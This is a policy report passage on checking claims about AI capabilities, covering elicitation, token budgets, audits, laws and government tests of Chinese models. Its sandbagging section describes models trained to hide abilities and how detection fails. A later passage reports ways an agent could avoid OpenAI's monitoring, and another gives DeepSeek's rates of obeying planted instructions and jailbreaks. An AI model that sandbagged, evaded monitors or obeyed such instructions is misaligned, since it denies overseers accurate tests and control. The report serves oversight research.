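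### How much elicitation changes the result

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without details of the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration. It cites work by METR in which better elicitation made more difference on certain agent tasks than a newer version of the model did.

Sometimes a few words of encouragement are enough to reveal a capability. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against the encryption standard AES, the model repeatedly concluded that this was impossible and stopped. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and not to change the target. Within days it found an attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of the 10 rounds, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack is still far too slow to use. But if the researcher had accepted the first runs, Anthropic would have recorded that the model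 failed to improve on known attacks.

The budget is easier to measure. Evaluators usually cap how many tokens a model may use in one attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results on its hacking puzzles as a time horizon, which is how many hours a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of larger budgets in other fields.

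| Test | Change in token budget | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking puzzles | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 to 5 million | +11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | +0.3 points |
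| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | +0.3 points |

A low token cap can lead an evaluator to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a capability. No model completed AISI's 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who capped attempts at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete it.

If a model's score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, which makes claims about the models' limits more believable. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau may come from the test procedure, and that different tools might raise the score.

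Feedback also affects how well a model scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right. An attacker trying to break into a server gets this kind of feedback automatically, while someone making a pathogen may wait weeks for it. A hacking test that withholds feedback is therefore likely to understate the danger more than a biology test that does.

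Fine-tuning, or extra training on examples, can reveal abilities that prompts miss. Researchers have tested this with models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovers the ability without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough to recover it. But when researchers hid coding ability with "circuit breaking", a safety method that disrupts a model's internal processing, only fine-tuning recovered it.

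No evaluator can try everything, so a sensible target is to match what a likely attacker could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on this. One policy got 75 percent because it tied elicitation to attackers' resources but didn't say what those resources were. The right level of elicitation also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a claim about one should always include fine-tuning. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer sells that service or someone steals the weights.

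### When the model may be holding back

A low score may also mean that the model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by January AISI had found that some models can sandbag when told to, but had found no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously.

In a controlled study in December 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tested whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could be detected. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says the study covered ten detection methods.

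Training worked better than detection. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also reports that the same training sometimes raised honest models' scores, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

Training can also raise the scores of honest models, which is a serious problem for catching sandbaggers. If 2 of 100 models are sandbagging, and training raises the scores of both of them and of 15 honest models, only 2 of the 17 models flagged are sandbaggers. This is much less of a problem for checking a claim that a capability is absent, because all 17 models can do more than the original test suggested. The ability is just as useful to an attacker whether the model had been hiding it or the test had failed to elicit it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers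 use this kind of training for now, even though it is a poor way to detect sandbagging.

Training might also teach the model a skill it didn't have before. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same training to an older model known to lack the skill. If the older model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

The researchers in this experiment knew the right answers and could train on them, but future evaluators may not have that advantage. The Decoder points out that for work such as judging research ideas, people may not be able to tell a deliberately mediocre answer from a good one. Evaluators would then have no reliable score and no correct examples to train on. A model trained to underperform may also behave differently from one that underperforms for its own reasons.

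### Expiry dates

A claim that a model lacks a capability usually gets weaker with time, even if the model doesn't change, because people find better prompts and build better tools, and computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work like the $100,000 attack on HAWK would cost about $7,700 a year later and $600 a year after that.

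A developer could therefore put an expiry date on each claim that a model lacks a capability, based on how far the test budget exceeded what a likely attacker can spend. If the test budget was k times the attacker's and costs fall 13-fold each year, the attacker could afford the same effort after 12 × ln(k) / ln(13) months.

| Test budget compared with the attacker's | Time until the attacker can afford the same |
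|---|---|
| Equal | None |
| 3 times | 5 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 100 times | 22 months |

After that date, nobody should rely on the claim without a new test, though its expiry doesn't make it false. The developer would have to renew the claim, narrow it, or apply the safeguards it would use if it couldn't rule out the capability.

The strongest objection is that the 13-fold fall in cost describes AI in general, and much of it comes from newer, more efficient models. The cost of running any one model probably falls more slowly. The table therefore suits a claim such as "nobody with $10,000 can do this using AI" better than "Model X can't do this". For Model X, the table's date is cautious, and the developer could extend it by showing how its own prices and tools have changed.

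If scores levelled off at a level of spending well below the attacker's budget, as they did on HealthBench, cheaper tokens won't change much, and the claim can reasonably stand for longer. It should still expire, because better tools or fine-tuning could raise the plateau.

Retesting is expensive too, particularly for the long tasks that matter most. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs. Until those methods are reliable, a developer could use the best new tools to retest only the tasks on which the model came closest to succeeding.

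Any fixed period may also prove wrong. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI roughly halved its estimate of the doubling time for hacking time horizons from its November 2025 figure of eight months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. A date can also give false comfort. HAWK, for example, was broken only two months after passing a review. Claims should therefore expire early if something relevant happens, such as someone publishing a much better attack tool or a result like van Gent and Pulles's.

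An expiry date is least useful for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The safety margin has to be large enough at release to cover the whole time people might use the model. At a 13-fold fall each year, a three-year margin would mean testing with about 2,200 times the attacker's budget, which is seldom affordable. A developer that can't do this should assume that attackers will eventually get more out of the model than its tests did.

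## Who checks the claims of companies and states

An expiry date on a claim helps only if someone is able and willing to repeat the test. Quantum computing has had many such people, but in AI most of the people who fit that description work for the developer or need its permission.

### Rivals who didn't have to ask

IBM, a direct competitor of Google's, disputed the Sycamore claim. The group that first matched the chip's fidelity worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had an academic incentive to publish such a result. Google's researchers in turn challenged USTC's claim by imitating its photon data. All of these critics used their own computers and published when they liked, without needing the claimant's machine.

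A quantum company is tempted to exaggerate, but an AI developer can gain from errors in either direction. Overstating a model's abilities attracts customers and investors, as critics said of Mythos Preview, while understating its dangers can mean fewer safeguards and an earlier release. The same company may want security firms to believe that a model is very good at finding software flaws, and regulators to believe that it would be little help to an attacker. An outsider should therefore consider who a claim was written for and compare it with what the developer has told other audiences.

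Evaluators, like members of a closed panel, may judge a developer leniently to keep access to its next model. IBM did not risk losing such access when it disputed Google's 2019 claim of quantum supremacy.

### What outside evaluators can see

Four levels of access allow quite different checks:

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What ordinary users can get the model to do | Safeguards hide some of the model's abilities |
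| Outputs of the model without safeguards | What it can do with the evaluator's own prompts and tools | The model may be sandbagging, or may not be the version on sale |
| Model internals, such as the weights | Whether fine-tuning reveals more | The developer may have run other tests and kept quiet about them |
| Internal records and staff | How many versions the developer tried, and whether it followed its own policy | Records can be incomplete |

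Most outside assessments stop at the first level, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators usually get deeper access through a private contract, and the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. METR had to take the answers largely on trust, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

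Access to internal systems can reveal problems that no test of outputs would find. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

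Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, which is close to the cryptographer's standard for quantum computers. The best current practice reaches only level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, with auditors seeing more confidential information and relying less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, partly because they need better technology, such as secure hardware for running evaluations.

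Researchers who have only the public product face another obstacle, since a developer's terms of service may forbid the probing that a safety test requires. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, and proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. These measures would help researchers test a product's safeguards, but wouldn't give them access to the model without those safeguards.

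### Who pays the evaluators

The UK government funds AISI. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has taken free model access and computing credits. Other evaluators work for a fee, as Deloitte did when it graded the plans in Anthropic's biology trials.

A fee doesn't make an audit's result wrong, but it becomes a serious problem if the developer can quietly hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable report. If each auditor independently has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw, a developer that hires four has a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8^4) of finding at least one that missed it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this, along with public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry. They also recommend payment models that make auditors less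 dependent on the companies they audit.

The proposal would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal's many co-authors include people at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI systems, so some of them could gain work from it. The case for deeper access is still convincing, because readers can check it against what happened with GPT-5.

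On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties and that Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

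Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, not what the model can do, so an auditor could approve a company's testing process without running a single test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the problem of who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but that doesn't make the problem less serious.

Auditors also need agreed methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, so the first auditors will start work before the guide is final.

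### What the law requires

As of December 2026, most of the relevant laws require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Few require an outsider to test anything.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
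| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Outside evaluation for companies that sign the code, with exceptions |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | None for developers | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |

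The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says New York's law covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

Two parts of California's SB 53 are directly relevant to capability claims. Large developers must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so readers can see when nobody outside was involved. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable. A developer that hides a failed test risks more under this provision than one that calls a model safe after a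 weak test, which probably risks little.

The EU code goes furthest on testing. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models before release. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out in July 2025, but the AI Act's own duties apply to companies that don't sign.

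The US federal approach relies on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order in the table, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are advanced enough to be covered. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

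The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Keeping test questions secret is sensible, but if the rules are secret too, outsiders can't tell what a model passed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the criterion for which models the government reviews.

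Commentators disagree about whether the framework is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that five companies had submitted models for government testing before the order, which suggests that they saw some benefit. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. After that, few developers would refuse a request for access. They might also hesitate to dispute the government's findings in public.

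These rules may not last. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes audits by independent verification organisations. Pillsbury (2026) notes that a bipartisan draft from the same week would temporarily override some state AI laws. Since January 2026, the Justice Department has had a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*.

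### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, much as anyone could simulate Google's published circuits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has repeatedly tested Chinese models this way.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

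Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a hit piece and pointed out that it contained no evidence of malicious code, hidden access or stolen data. That objection weakens Lutnick's framing more than it weakens the measurements, which Hartford accepts as facts. But the 94 percent figure matters less for serious misuse than it seems to, because anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether.

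The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 led to a more technical argument. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. It used a method from exam scoring, in which every model i has an ability θ and every task j has a difficulty δ. The chance of success is

> p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so Opus 4.6 has about three times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 76 percent chance.

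Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of the nine benchmarks produce most of the gap. CAISI's own scores bear this out:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 63% | 46% |
| Average of the other six | 87% | 88% |

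Each of the three tests has a weakness. CAISI ran only some of the hacking puzzles on DeepSeek V4 and estimated its results on the rest. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so nobody else can repeat it. The abstract reasoning scores use a different method from the public leaderboard.

But the other six benchmarks can't settle the matter either, because both models score near the maximum on most of them. CAISI had also kept two of the three disputed benchmarks apart as uncontaminated, which makes them harder to pass from memory. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. So DeepSeek V4 probably was behind on the kinds of task that matter most for hacking.

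The figure of eight months is shakier. Brand and Lambert say that CAISI used a basic set-up with a fixed token budget, not the coding tools that the models were trained to use. CAISI kept the tools and budgets the same to make the comparison fair. In quantum computing, Kapit, Love and colleagues (2025) likewise call for head-to-head tests under carefully controlled conditions in *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*. Identical conditions are right for ranking two models, but a test of how dangerous a model is should give it the tools that suit it best, since an attacker would use those. CAISI's budget of a million tokens for hacking puzzles was also small, given that the models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million.

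Other estimates put the lag somewhat lower. Brand and Lambert cite an Epoch AI index that shows open models staying roughly three to seven months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind. CAISI had contrasted its finding of eight months with the two months implied by DeepSeek's benchmark scores, but DeepSeek's stated estimate was much closer to CAISI's.

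None of this suggests that DeepSeek invented its numbers. Epoch AI has compared developers' published scores on the science test GPQA Diamond with its own measurements. Google reported 86.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8. Mistral reported 48.6 percent for one of its models, and Epoch AI measured 51.3. Both differences are within the margin of error. A developer would be foolish to misreport a result that anyone can repeat, but it can still choose which results to report.

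CAISI's later assessments show a smaller gap in hacking. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 as similar overall to an American model released six months earlier. It rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, and AISI found the same in its own tests.

That month the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

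| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full control of the browser engine | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| 32-step network attack, average steps completed | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| 32-step network attack, finished | Not given | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The institutes ran the American models with their safeguards off, which only the developers could allow. Without that permission, others can now repeat only the Kimi K3 half of the comparison.

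CAISI, the evaluator, isn't neutral. It has been renamed to match Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the centre's tasks. In June 2026, after reports that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its test results, a Republican senator asked officials to let it keep publishing them (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre has published several assessments since then, but the ones on NIST's list are all of Chinese models. Readers who want a government's assessment of an American model have to go to Britain's AISI.

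### When a state keeps its model closed

Outsiders often have little more than the claimant's word for what a closed model can do. In June 2026, the Chinese security firm 360 said that its Tulongfeng system was as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified this. The firm could have supported its claim without revealing the system, for example by publishing hashes of its reports on unpatched flaws.

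A state that keeps a military or intelligence model secret may not claim anything, but outsiders can still look at its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A training run that takes three months in Tennessee would take about three and a half years at the Chinese site, if both sites ran equally efficiently.

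This is weak evidence that China lacks a particular capability. A state can combine several sites or rent computers abroad, and better training methods reduce the computing needed. It can also start from an open-weight model and add specialised training, as Z.ai did when it turned the base model of GLM-5.2 into the more capable GLM-5.3. Capacity is better evidence of how many copies of a model a state can run at once, which matters for large-scale hacking.

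Incident reports could also provide information. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither statement commits either side to reporting any particular kind of incident or to letting the other verify a report. Such a channel might reveal that a model had done something unexpected, but it is unlikely to reveal what a state's best model can do when used deliberately.

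### Rival developers and rival states as challengers

Rival AI developers have the skills and computers that evaluators often lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

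The exercise showed that competitors can criticise each other's models in public without falling out. But it focused much more on how the models tend to behave than on the most dangerous things they could do. Each company also needed the other's consent, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline next time. Google could not refuse IBM's scrutiny in this way.

Competitors' motives also limit their usefulness as checkers. A company has good reason to debunk a rival's boast, as AISLE tried to do with Mythos Preview, but less reason to prove that a rival's model is dangerous, because the finding could bring stricter rules for everyone, including itself. Two companies that test each other every year may also come to an unspoken agreement to go easy on each other. A closed challenge group with teams from several rivals, run by a third-party evaluator, would be safer.

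Rival states have a stronger motive to find fault and don't need each other's approval to test open-weight models or public products. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory in China tested Chinese and American models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and found that none crossed its "red lines". But states can't access each other's closed models without their safeguards, and the US framework won't change that. A source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about being in them.

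A government may also exaggerate a rival's weakness to win customers, or the rival's strength to win funding for its own programme. Findings that go against the checker's interest therefore deserve the most weight, because the checker has no obvious reason to report them unless they are true. For example, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and DeepSeek admitted that its model was months behind.
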